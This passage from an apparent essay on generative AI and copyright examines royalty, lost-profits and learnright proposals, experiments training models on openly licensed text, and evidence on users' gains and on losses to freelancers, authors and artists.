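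The proposal has not become law. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026 but had not prepared it by October 4, according to the Hindustan Times article *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

Developers and creators have both objected. Nasscom, India's IT trade body, had a representative on the committee and formally dissented, citing technical, economic and enforcement problems. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critical commentary, notes that in February 2024 the commerce ministry had said almost the opposite, that developers needed permission for commercial uses outside the existing exceptions.

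The most detailed criticism comes from the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law & Regulation, a research centre at an Indian law school. Its *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* predicts that the scheme would be expensive to run and do little for creators. The new organisations would have to check who wrote millions of works, remove duplicates and decide what each work was worth. Equal shares would be tiny, and shares based on the value of each work would be slow to calculate and open to bias.

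The centre also objects to a charge on worldwide revenue with no minimum threshold, because revenue is not profit. Suppose a start-up has $10 million in sales and $9.8 million in costs. A 5% royalty would take $500,000 and turn a profit of $200,000 into a loss of $300,000. A threshold would help small companies. A charge on profits would avoid this problem, but it would give companies a reason to report low profits.

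Another flaw is that the licence would cover past training, while the requirement of lawful access would apply only in future. A developer that had trained on pirated books could therefore get a licence for them afterwards. Authors who might have won damages in court would receive a share of the royalties instead.

The scheme might also fail to reach the largest developers. Indian copyright law applies only within India, so a company that copies and processes its data elsewhere may owe nothing, even if millions of Indians use its chatbot. OpenAI is already making a similar argument in the Delhi High Court, where the news agency ANI has sued it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026). The European proposal handles this better because it would charge for sales in the EU rather than for training there, so a company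 could avoid the levy only by giving up its EU customers.

In July 2026, the same court provisionally found that OpenAI's training was lawful and refused to halt it. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the court said that needing licences from many sources would make language models economically unviable. A single licence with one payment would avoid most of that difficulty. But if training is already lawful, developers need no licence, and to make them pay, parliament would have to create a duty that does not depend on infringement.

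### A claim for lost profits

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, would make developers pay for harm to creators instead of for using their work. In *How should we deal with copyright and AI?*, he describes a rule under which developers can train on whatever they want. A creator could not stop the training, but if she has lost money, she could then claim "lost profits", meaning what she would have earned if the AI had not existed, minus what she earns now.

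Gans developed the proposal in an essay of October 28, 2026. *Involuntary Credit* (Brinsa, 2026), a sympathetic but critical response, explains that only losses above a threshold would count. Creators would also give up statutory damages for training copies. These are fixed sums that US courts can award without proof of loss, up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement.

The economic argument for the rule comes from Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which assumes that there is too much content for developers and creators to negotiate over. A simple version of the model shows how it works. Suppose a novelist has 1,000 potential readers, who value her book at amounts spread evenly between nothing and $40. Her best price is $20, at which half of them buy it and she earns $10,000. A chatbot then gives each reader a one-in-five chance of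 getting an adequate imitation without buying the book. Everyone is now willing to pay 20% less, so her best price falls to $16. Half of them still buy, and she earns $8,000. In general,

earnings per potential reader = (1 − ρ) × x ÷ 4,

where x is the most that any reader would pay for the original and ρ is the chance of getting an imitation. Her lost profit is $2,000.

A novelist who expects such a loss will put less into her next book. In a 2024 draft, Gans used an illustrative cost formula in which an expected 20% loss reduces the quality she aims for by 20%. Paying her the $2,000 restores her reason to write a good book, and the developer can still train on everything. Gans finds that this rule produces more total benefit than either full copyright or none, provided the developer can afford the claims. If the only choices were full copyright and none, having none would be better when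 creators' work is very valuable for training compared with the harm they can expect.

The result does not apply where bargaining is practical. In an earlier version, Gans found that copyright protection does better than no protection for a small model trained on identifiable works, such as one built from a single newspaper's archive.

Gans's reasoning also leads to a different response to the comparison with human learning. Someone who answers questions about a television series from memory rarely reduces its makers' sales, so there is little reason to regulate her. On this account, people may learn freely because their learning does little harm, and this justification would not extend to a chatbot that did reduce the makers' sales.

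The rule would pay nothing to creators whose work helped an AI model but who lost no money. Gans's own economic model implies that better writing has the added benefit of making AI cheaper to train, but a lost-profits payment would not reward creators for that. In the example with a million users, the payment would aim to cover the $4 million in losses and would not redistribute the other $26 million.

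Creators who lost money might still receive nothing. With a $5,000 threshold, none of the 1,000 creators could claim, because each lost only $4,000. With no threshold, a creator who needed a $10,000 expert report to prove a $4,000 loss would probably give up. The model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone learns the size of each loss after the AI launches. A real court would have to separate the effect of one chatbot from other causes, such as a recession, a change in taste or competing chatbots. Brinsa argues that creators would have to finance their own compensation, and quotes Gans's concession that smaller ones "may struggle to obtain what they are owed".

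Developers also have reason to object. If they must make up the difference between what a creator earns and what she would have earned had the AI never existed, they could end up paying for ordinary competition. A copywriter whose clients now write their own adverts with a chatbot has lost money because of AI, whether or not anyone trained on her work. Few industries owe compensation to the people they displace, and the total could be enormous. A narrower rule would cover only losses from imitations of the creator's own work, but those losses are a small part of what worries most illustrators and copywriters.

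Brinsa also points out that one half of the bargain could take effect without the other. A US court can declare training fair use, but only Congress can create the new claim. Gans has filed a brief in the OpenAI litigation, and OpenAI has publicised it among the filings that support its position. If OpenAI wins and Congress does nothing, creators will lose their claim over training and get no insurance in return.

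### A right to charge for learning

In *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright,’* Malone and Pasquale (2026) would rather let a market set the price. US copyright law gives owners six exclusive rights, including the rights to copy a work and to perform it in public. Malone, a management professor at MIT, and Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, want to add a seventh that covers AI training. Developers would need a licence before training on a protected work, and the copyright holder could negotiate a fee or refuse to grant one. Auditors would check developers' data sources, and employees who reported unauthorised training would receive a reward.

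A learnright is a property rule, but it doesn't fully fit the case for asking first, because creators would have to register each work to be covered. *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?* reports that the scheme's designers expect many creators, perhaps most, not to bother. Malone and Pasquale call this an opt-in system, but creators would be opting in to protection rather than to the use of their work. Developers would owe no learnright fee for the work of a baker who had never heard of the register, and in practice they could use it without asking her.

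In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) expect the market to share revenue fairly because AI can learn from so many sources. But that abundance is more likely to keep the price of an ordinary essay close to zero. Creators would do better by bargaining together, and Malone and Pasquale suggest a clearinghouse like ASCAP, which collects royalties for American songwriters.

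But ASCAP operates under a court order from an antitrust case, which requires it to license anyone who applies and has a federal judge set the fee if the two sides cannot agree. A clearinghouse with enough power to raise the price of ordinary writing would probably face similar controls. The learnright would then work much like a liability rule, with the official price-setting that Malone and Pasquale hope to avoid.

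Supporters of payment also appeal to unjust enrichment, a legal principle under which someone who has gained unfairly at another person's expense must give up the gain, even without a contract. This would entitle creators to part of the developer's $10 million whether or not they had lost $4,000. A court would still have to decide whether the gain was unfair and at whose expense it came, and developers contest both points.

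### Payment and the right to refuse

Money will not satisfy creators who want developers to ask first. An illustrator may object to helping a machine imitate her, and a royalty would make her a paid supplier to a project she opposes. Payment is even less suitable for personal information. The parents of the unconscious child whose hospital photograph ended up in CommonPool presumably want the picture removed rather than a share of the proceeds.

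Supporters of compulsory payment can reply that developers currently neither ask nor pay most creators, so a royalty would be an improvement. This is a good practical argument in the United States, where a creator's refusal has little legal force, but it is weaker in Europe, where creators would have to give up their existing right to opt out.

Payment could also be combined with an opt-out. Gans accepts that a lost-profits rule conflicts with authors' moral rights and suggests adding an opt-out, as YouTube did when it faced similar problems. YouTube lets rightsholders either block a video that uses their material or collect its advertising revenue. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law & Regulation thinks an opt-out within India's scheme would remove less data than the EU's does now, because creators would have a financial reason to stay in.

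Calabresi and Melamed's town needed every parcel of land for its park, so a single refusal could stop the project. Developers can train a language model without any one essay, so they could pay for the work they use and leave out the work of anyone who objects, unless too many people object.

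## Could the models be built with permission?

Since 2023, developers have claimed in several versions that having to ask or pay would prevent the benefits of AI. Whether that is true is a factual question, and researchers have begun to test it. How many refusals a developer could accept and still build a model is a narrower factual question.

### How the claim has changed

The best-known claim that leading AI models need copyrighted work comes from OpenAI's *Written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024), which a UK House of Lords committee published in January 2024. OpenAI argued that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", because copyright covers nearly everything people write or draw, including forum posts and scraps of code. It added that a model limited to public domain books and drawings more than a century old might be "an interesting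 experiment" but would not meet people's needs.

The claim is true but has little bearing on whether the models could be built with permission, because openly licensed work such as Wikipedia is also under copyright. OpenAI compared using everything with using only very old work. It left out openly licensed work, work that developers pay for and work whose owners agree when asked, although it mentions a deal with the Associated Press in the same document.

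By 2025, OpenAI was making a more modest claim. The UK government had proposed letting developers train on any accessible work unless its owner opted out, and OpenAI wanted an exception with no opt-out. In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), OpenAI warned that an opt-out might make most copyrighted data unavailable, leaving only the richest firms with enough varied data for advanced models. Developers would also have to check for newly reserved works before every training run. OpenAI expected this to raise costs and slow updates, and thought it might leave Britain with "less capable models".

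Anthropic's claim about how much text training requires has grown stronger. When book authors sued the company, it argued that copying millions of books was reasonably necessary for training, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). On September 8, 2026, in music publishers' lawsuit over song lyrics, it told the court that a general-purpose model required essentially all the text publicly available on the internet, as summarized in PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). In the same filing, Anthropic described the effect of any single item as marginal and wrote, "What matters is having a large and diverse set of materials," as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic files reply for judgment against music publishers' US copyright claims* (2026).

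These statements use "necessary" in different senses. It could mean that nobody could build a useful model with permission, that a model built with permission would be weaker, or that it would cost more. Only the first sense implies that asking permission would eliminate the benefit. If the model would be weaker, the size of the loss matters. If it would only cost more, the public can still have the benefit, and the dispute is about who pays the extra cost.

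### Models trained on openly licensed text

Researchers have since run something close to the experiment that OpenAI dismissed. Talkie 1930, a model with 13 billion parameters, was trained only on text written up to 1930, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares it with models whose training text ends between 1875 and 1913. *Chronologic* (2026) tested Talkie on questions about the past, which should suit a model trained on old text. The version trained to follow instructions scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 94.4. OpenAI was right that such a model would not meet today's needs. But old text may not be the main reason, because Qwen2.5 7B, a small model trained on modern text, scored only 25.5.

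A fairer test uses modern text that anyone may reuse. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, code, government documents, wikis and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, on one trillion and two trillion tokens of this text, and compared them with models of the same size trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. The one-trillion-token model beat models such as Llama 1 and MPT on more than half the benchmarks, and by a wide margin on programming. The two-trillion-token model was competitive with Llama 2, OLMo and an early DeepSeek model.

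Comma lagged on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and on PIQA, which tests practical knowledge of physical objects. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sport, all of which are scarce in their collection. The baker's blog is therefore the kind of material that is hardest to replace with openly licensed text, even though the Common Pile includes a community recipe site.

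Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) trained models with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters on Common Corpus, a multilingual collection of about two trillion tokens. The table compares the larger model's scores with those of similar models trained on less restricted data.

| Test | Common Corpus model (1.2B) | Gemma 3 (1B) | XGLM (1.7B) | OLMo (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBLiMP (grammar) | 0.797 | 0.799 | 0.710 | 0.699 |
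| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 0.526 | 0.594 | 0.569 | 0.517 |
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 0.541 | 0.593 | 0.574 | 0.518 |

Each question on these tests offers two options, so guessing would score about 0.5. The Common Corpus model scores almost the same as Google's Gemma on grammar, but it does little better than guessing on stories and on cause and effect. Langlais and colleagues say their collection is large enough to train only small models.

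Later models have also been small. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on the Common Pile. It outperformed other open models of its size but trailed the larger Comma models and models trained on legally riskier text. *Mimir* (2026) presents two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters that reason and follow instructions well but contain relatively little factual knowledge. Some of their data came under the EU's exception for research institutions, which does not require the owner's permission.

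In the most useful comparison, *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) trained the same kind of model on each dataset. At every scale tested, the text used for Comma and the English part of Common Corpus ranked below all the carefully filtered datasets that included unlicensed pages. A third permissive dataset came close to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value, but only because it did far better on two tests where training on text written like instructions helps. FineWeb-Edu led 0.64 to 0.59 on the other nine tests.

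That third dataset, which *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes, relies heavily on text from other AI models. Those models have permissive licences, but their developers may have trained them on scraped pages, so scraped work may still contribute indirectly to the dataset. Kandpal and colleagues left out AI-written text because it is unclear whether a model trained on unlicensed work can produce text that is free to license.

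All of these models are far behind the leading ones. Comma roughly matched models released in 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, which is about the same size but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat it on most benchmarks in 2025, and the best systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are now much stronger than either. Openly licensed text is also scarce, and Comma's makers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens. Part of the gap is due to money, since no university group could afford to train a leading model even on the whole web.

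The experiments therefore refute the claim that useful models are impossible without unlicensed work. They are consistent with the claim that leading models would be weaker, but they don't show by how much. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who chose an open licence may never have considered AI training, so the licence is not quite the same as permission for it. Many open licences also require credit, and researchers still have no reliable way to trace a model's answer to the pages it drew on.

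### Leaving out those who refuse

Respecting refusals is much easier than collecting permissions, and so far it appears to have little effect on model performance. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, started with FineWeb-Edu and removed every site that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one using the full dataset and the other using the reduced one. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full dataset averaged 42.5 and the other averaged 42.8.

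The reduced dataset's tiny lead comes entirely from one test, Winogrande. Without it, the full dataset would lead by about 0.3 points, so the two are best treated as tied. The model trained with refusals respected did worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at spotting false statements written to mislead.

The researchers then removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, and the average barely changed. Other sites had repeated much of the same information, and some had copied the articles themselves. Passages matching *New York Times* articles appeared in 0.35% of the documents before the newspaper's own site was removed and in 0.27% afterward.

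These results support an opt-out at this scale, and Fan and colleagues recommend that developers respect robots.txt. But 92% of the text remained after the opt-outs, and hardly anyone had given permission for it. An opt-in rule would remove most of this remaining text, including the reposted articles that made up for what the opt-outs removed. The researchers also don't know whether the result would hold for larger models or with many more sites opting out.

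### What licensing deals cover

Developers could add licensed work to openly licensed work, and rightsholders argue that a licensing market already exists. The RIAA, the American record labels' trade body, argues in its *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the lyrics case, that licensing would not halt AI development. Kupferschmid (2026) makes the same argument on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*. In late 2025, the record companies Universal and Warner each agreed to license music to Udio, which makes a music generator.

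A music generator's developer can license much of what it wants in a few deals because it needs recordings from a small number of large owners, while a chatbot's developer needs text from millions of people. OpenAI says AI companies make deals for works that are not available on the open market, such as archival material and supplementary film footage. Its own partnerships with news organisations help it display current news in search results. Deals like these supplement the data scraped from the web rather than replace it.

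Few developers publish what they pay for licences. The *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported that News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, but that sum also covers the right to display its journalism. The publisher HarperCollins offered an AI company three-year licences for some of its nonfiction at $5,000 a book, with half going to the author, and asked each author first. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors came to roughly $3,000 a book, but it resolved claims over pirated copies and gave Anthropic no licence for future training.

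A price that works for selected books cannot work for the whole web. If a book contains about 100,000 tokens, $5,000 is five cents a token. For a corpus the size of Llama 3's,

15,000,000,000,000 tokens × $0.05 = $750 billion.

No developer could pay that. But nobody has proposed paying book prices for forum posts, and Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote a training set at low wage rates would cost billions of dollars. OpenAI complained of added costs in its 2025 submission, but in the same document it mentioned a project to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. If the bill is a few billion dollars, "more expensive" is a weak reason for not paying, at least for the largest developers.

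Developers have also paid for books without asking anyone's permission to train on them. The court's *Order on Fair Use* in the authors' case records that Anthropic bought printed books, tore off the bindings and scanned every page. The money went to the booksellers, and authors received nothing from the sale of second-hand copies.

The strongest objection to licensing is that it would leave out work nobody manages. *Permission to Learn*, a paper from the British think tank Onward, gives the example of an old blog. *The German Commons* (2025), which offers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, also calls consent infeasible at the scale of the web, but neither point is an argument against a levy.

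Onward adds that legally safe collections can skew a model towards white, Western and male perspectives. This concern has some basis, since much public domain text is more than 80 years old, and Langlais and colleagues had to build a filter for its offensive language. Still, their collection includes at least 10 billion tokens in each of nine languages, so openly licensed data need not be narrow in every respect. Onward also cites a survey in which 99% of AI developers said AI development relied on mining public data. A technology trade group commissioned the survey, and it covers how developers work now, so it doesn't show whether they could manage without that data.

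### Which work serves which benefit

Defenders of free training often point to benefits in medicine and science, but the disputed data is often novels, songs and illustrations. A benefit justifies collecting a kind of work only if that work helps produce it.

The best evidence on how different kinds of copyrighted work affect a model comes from Norway, where the government wanted facts on which to base a payment scheme for authors. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024), the National Library provided most of the country's books and newspapers, with rightsholders' consent to the research. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on other text, then trained copies of it further on different kinds of copyrighted work. They compared each copy with the original on 28 Norwegian language tasks.

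Training on newspapers improved the average score by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%, while fiction lowered it by 1.40%. Some of the gains may come from the extra training itself, but the fiction model had the same amount and still did worse. The fiction model produced more varied prose, though, and the tests did not measure storytelling well. Novels may therefore help most with creative writing, where a model is also most likely to compete with novelists.

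The gains from protected work almost disappeared when the team started with Mistral 7B, a model already trained on a large, mostly English collection. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that the amount of text may matter more than its quality or licence. They also note that Mistral may have been trained on similar protected work, since its developer has not disclosed the training data.

Fan and colleagues took a model trained only on sites that allowed crawling and added selected excluded pages near the end of training. Adding medical sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0. Adding news or mathematics and science sites made no clear difference. The improvement appeared after 1.7 trillion tokens of training but not after 100 billion, which may mean that such gaps grow with scale. This result gives developers a reason to want medical publishers' work,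 but no reason to take an illustrator's portfolio.

None of these experiments involved pictures. A model that reads X-rays presumably needs X-rays far more than fantasy art, though drawings might teach it something about shapes in general. If image generators mainly make more pictures, as Sloan argued, their defenders cannot justify scraping illustrations by pointing to a medical discovery.

Developers reply that this sorting is based on a misunderstanding of how models learn, because general ability comes from training on a broad range of text. In April 2026, Anthropic told the court in the lyrics case that the songs helped Claude "understand human language and enable progress and productivity in science", according to PYMNTS. MLex's *Claude transforms music lyrics it learned from, Anthropic says in US case* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that training gives the model abilities far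 beyond the text it learned from, including reasoning and programming.

Part of this reply is well supported. Kandpal and colleagues and Langlais and colleagues cite research showing that training on computer code improves reasoning in ordinary language. Someone who chose training data by matching its subject to the intended benefit would have left code out of a model meant for essays, and the model would have been worse. But this does not show that training on lyrics helps, and plenty of code is available under open licences. Anthropic also said in September that it collected lyrics only as a byproduct, which makes it hard to argue that progress in science needed them.

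### An experiment that would settle the question

Developers could test the claim by training several models that differ only in their data. They would train one on the usual scraped collection and another only on work covered by an open licence, a paid licence or explicit consent. For each of the others, they would remove one kind of work from the scraped collection, such as lyrics, novels, illustrations or personal blogs, including copies on other sites. In some versions, they would replace the removed work with an equal amount of other material, to separate the value of that kind of work from the value of having more data.

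The researchers would need to repeat this at several sizes, because the main unknown is whether the gap grows or shrinks as models get larger. They would also need several runs at each size, because one unusual result can reverse a small difference, as Winogrande did. They should test for the benefits that developers advertise, including mathematical research, diagnosis, programming and translation, and include the price of the licences in the accounts.

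Public institutions can run smaller versions of the experiment. The Norwegian team trained 17 models using 270,000 hours of processor time. Only the large developers could run the experiment at the scale of their best models, and they already have the data and the computers. A company that tells a court it needed essentially all public text is therefore best placed to show what it would lose without some of that text.

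If the model trained with permission matched the scraped one on mathematics and medicine but wrote worse song lyrics, the scientific benefits would no longer be a reason to take songs without asking. If removing almost any kind of work from the training data made every ability worse, and the loss grew with scale, the developers' argument from breadth would be much stronger. They could then say that the public would lose something substantial if they had to ask everyone first, though they would still have to explain why they could not pay.

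## Who has gained and who has lost so far

Generative AI has given hundreds of millions of people a useful tool, mostly free of charge, and has cost some writers, translators and artists part of their income. The gains are large but do not reach everyone. The losses are harder to interpret because the main studies measure competition from AI in general, and that competition would hurt some creators even if developers had asked permission to use every work they trained on.

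### How many people use it

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Chinese technology site DoNews. If those figures are right, about eleven in twelve users pay nothing. The number of people may be smaller, because OpenAI admits that someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

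Microsoft (2026) estimates the share of working-age people who use any generative AI product by scaling up activity on its own platforms to each country's population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) describes this method as less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) gives Microsoft's worldwide figure for the second quarter of 2026 as 18.8%. That is about a billion people across all AI products, fewer than OpenAI reports for ChatGPT alone. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but both imply that most adults don't use generative AI.

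These counts leave out anyone who benefits from AI without using it, for example through faster medical research.

### What free use is worth

Economists measure the benefit of a free product by its consumer surplus, the difference between what it is worth to users and what they pay. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

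More people accept as the offer rises. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers, which can be written as

share who refuse p dollars = 1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ m)^b),

where m is the median, the offer that half of users would refuse, and b is how quickly refusals fall as offers rise. The median was $11.48 a month. The mean, which is the area under the curve up to $500, was $124.50. The yearly total is therefore

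$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion.

According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the total value to users had reached $183 billion by July 2026. The increase came entirely from new users, since the average value per user fell slightly.

The mean is almost eleven times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. About 12% refused even $500. Counted at exactly $500 each, they contribute $60 to the mean, nearly half of it. The total may be too low, since some of these people would presumably have refused $1,000.

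Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, so the answers may not match what people would do. The question was also about giving up AI while everyone else kept it. A copywriter might refuse $500 because her competitors would still have chatbots, even if she would prefer a world where nobody had them. This is a realistic worry, because *From Producing to Validating* (2026) reports that freelancers have readily adopted AI for client work while demand for their labour has fallen.

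Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not subtract creators' losses or add the value of scientific discoveries, and they say that their study is not a full account of welfare. The survey also compares AI with no AI, which is a bigger problem for the dispute over scraping because critics mostly want developers to build AI with permission or payment. If users valued a model built that way 90% as much, only a tenth of the $172 billion, about $17 billion, would depend on training without permission or payment. The true percentage cannot be estimated from the survey.

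### What the developers have earned

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that consumers capture most of the gains, because consumers worldwide spent only an estimated $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025. Collis earlier estimated that consumers' share in the United States in 2024 was about 93%. Both comparisons are incomplete. The $14.2 billion excludes business customers, who supplied more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026.

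OpenAI had annualized revenue of $25 billion at the end of February 2026, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026). Search Engine Land put the company's value at $852 billion, which reflects what investors expect it to earn later, not money it has already made from creators' work. OpenAI has since built an advertising business with annualized revenue of $1 billion, which it says in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* helps fund free access.

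High revenue alone does not show that the public lost. If someone pays $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $60 a month to her, she gains $40 and the developer receives $20. The developer spends much of that $20 on chips and electricity.

Developers' revenue is also a poor measure of what creators have lost. If a magazine replaces a $1,000 commission with a picture made using a $20 subscription, the illustrator loses $1,000, less whatever she can earn in the time freed up. The developer receives only $20, and the magazine saves the other $980. A developer could run at a loss while its customers save large sums they used to pay creators.

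### Freelance writers, translators and artists

The best evidence on creators' income comes from websites where clients hire freelancers, because researchers can follow the jobs and payments. Most studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group exposed to AI with the change in a group that AI affects less. If writers' earnings fell by 8% after ChatGPT's release and the other group's fell by 3%, the researchers would attribute the remaining 5 percentage points to ChatGPT. This is reasonable if both groups' earnings would have changed by the same percentage without ChatGPT.

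The table gives results collected in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) and *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). The first row comes from Hui and colleagues (2024) and the next two from Demirci and colleagues (2025).

| Type of work | Comparison group | Change after generative AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Writing freelancers on Upwork | Less exposed occupations | 2% fewer jobs and 5% lower earnings a month |
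| Job postings for writing and coding | More manual jobs | 21% fewer |
| Job postings for image creation | More manual jobs | 17% fewer |
| Freelance translators | Web developers | Fewer tasks and lower average earnings |

Postings fell much more than jobs per freelancer, probably in part because some people left the platforms, which would mean more work for those who stayed. Translators' prices changed little, so they seem to have lost income mainly because they got fewer jobs. These studies mostly measured the effects of tools from 2022 and 2023, which were far weaker than today's. The losses may have grown since.

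Results for artists are less consistent than those for writers. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a paper on freelancing in Kenya, describes one study that found no effect on image work and another that found losses similar to those in writing. It is also unclear whether skill protects people. The Kenyan paper says better freelancers suffered less, whereas *From Producing to Validating* says experienced, top-rated freelancers fared no better than the rest and may have fared worst.

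Teutloff and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, found that demand rose for skilled freelancers in fields that AI complements, such as machine-learning programming, while novices in those fields lost work. In writing and translation, demand fell most for short jobs.

### Authors and the flood of books

Amazon's bookshop offers a test of market dilution. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, then matched the novels to daily sales data. Novels with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the sample but earned 11.3% of the revenue in their first months. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. The most successful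 one sold 80,431 copies and took in $643,000 before Amazon's cut.

Over the period, the number of books selling each quarter grew 19.2-fold while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by about 54%. The real damage is probably smaller, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. It therefore starts with only new releases and gradually fills with older titles, which usually sell more slowly.

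Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by counting only pre-orders and sales in the first 90 days after release. From 2023 to 2025 releases, revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so poor sales of AI books cannot fully explain the decline. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where revenue per selling book with no detected AI text rose by 35%. AI text appeared latest in that genre and was least common there.

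Dilution would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. Revenue per book rose in 2024, when AI books were already spreading, and the genres may differ in other ways, such as how readers' tastes have changed. An influx of inexperienced human authors would also lower the average.

*AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) gives a more favourable account. Monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text. Books with AI text attracted fewer readers than others, but the extra choice still made readers slightly better off. An earlier version, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, drew on more than 330,000 titles and estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus by about 7% in 2025. Authors who were active before large language models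 spread have since released more books, and their output of books without AI has held steady.

The two studies are compatible because Reimers and Waldfogel measured releases, ratings and sales ranks, not authors' incomes. An author who used to publish one book a year and earn $8,000 from it might now publish two and earn $3,000 from each. She would count as more productive despite earning $2,000 less a year.

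### Pictures and music

Evidence from image sites suggests that AI is displacing human artists' work. Goldberg and Lam (2025), as summarised by Reimers and Waldfogel, found that AI tools brought more creators and more variety to a large stock-image marketplace but sharply reduced the output of images made without AI. Kim and colleagues (2026) found that established creators of anime- and manga-style art produced less after an image generator launched. Neither study measures the artists' loss in dollars. An artist may produce less because she gets fewer commissions, or because she has moved to other work that pays as well.

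Surveys give a bleaker picture, but they cannot separate the effects of AI from other causes. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 verified professional artists, who reported overwhelmingly negative effects, including fewer job opportunities, more stress, and pressure from clients and employers to use AI. The artists know their trade well, so their reports are good evidence of how it has changed. But the survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much work they would have had without AI, and artists with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

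The streaming service Deezer says it receives about 75,000 AI-generated songs a day, or 44% of its uploads, according to PulseAugur's *AI-generated content floods Amazon e-books and music platforms*. These figures measure supply, but a musician loses money only if people listen to those songs instead of hers, or if the songs take a share of the royalties.

### Training or competition

Even a perfect measurement of creators' losses would not show how much training without permission had cost them, because generators trained with permission would also compete with them. Suppose an illustrator earned $40,000 a year before image generators existed and earns $20,000 now, but would earn $24,000 if all generators had been trained with permission. Of her $20,000 loss, $4,000 would then come from training without permission and $16,000 from AI competition she would have faced anyway.

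The freelance and book studies are attempts to estimate something like the illustrator's full $20,000 loss. To separate the effect of scraping from that of AI competition in general, researchers would need to know the $24,000 she would have earned if generators had been trained without scraped work. Nobody can observe that figure directly, because the most widely used generators were trained on scraped work. An illustrator who objects to AI competition itself can complain about the whole $20,000, but only $4,000 counts if she objects just to scraping.

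The split also depends on whose work the imagined developer leaves out. Removing one illustrator's drawings would hardly change the generator, so her loss from the use of her own work is probably close to zero, unless people put her name in prompts to get pictures in her style, as they did with Greg Rutkowski. Removing every picture used without permission might make the generator much worse and save far more of her commissions. Illustrators therefore have a much stronger claim together than any one of them has alone, as in Parfit's example where each pint of water barely helps anyone but many pints together relieve many people's thirst.

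Programmers would probably face AI competition even if developers had asked permission first, since the Comma models did especially well at programming after training only on openly licensed and public domain text. Translators probably would too, because long before ChatGPT, translation software was learning from official documents that parliaments and the United Nations publish in several languages. Illustrators have a better case for blaming scraping, but that case is untested because experiments with openly licensed and public domain data have mostly involved text.

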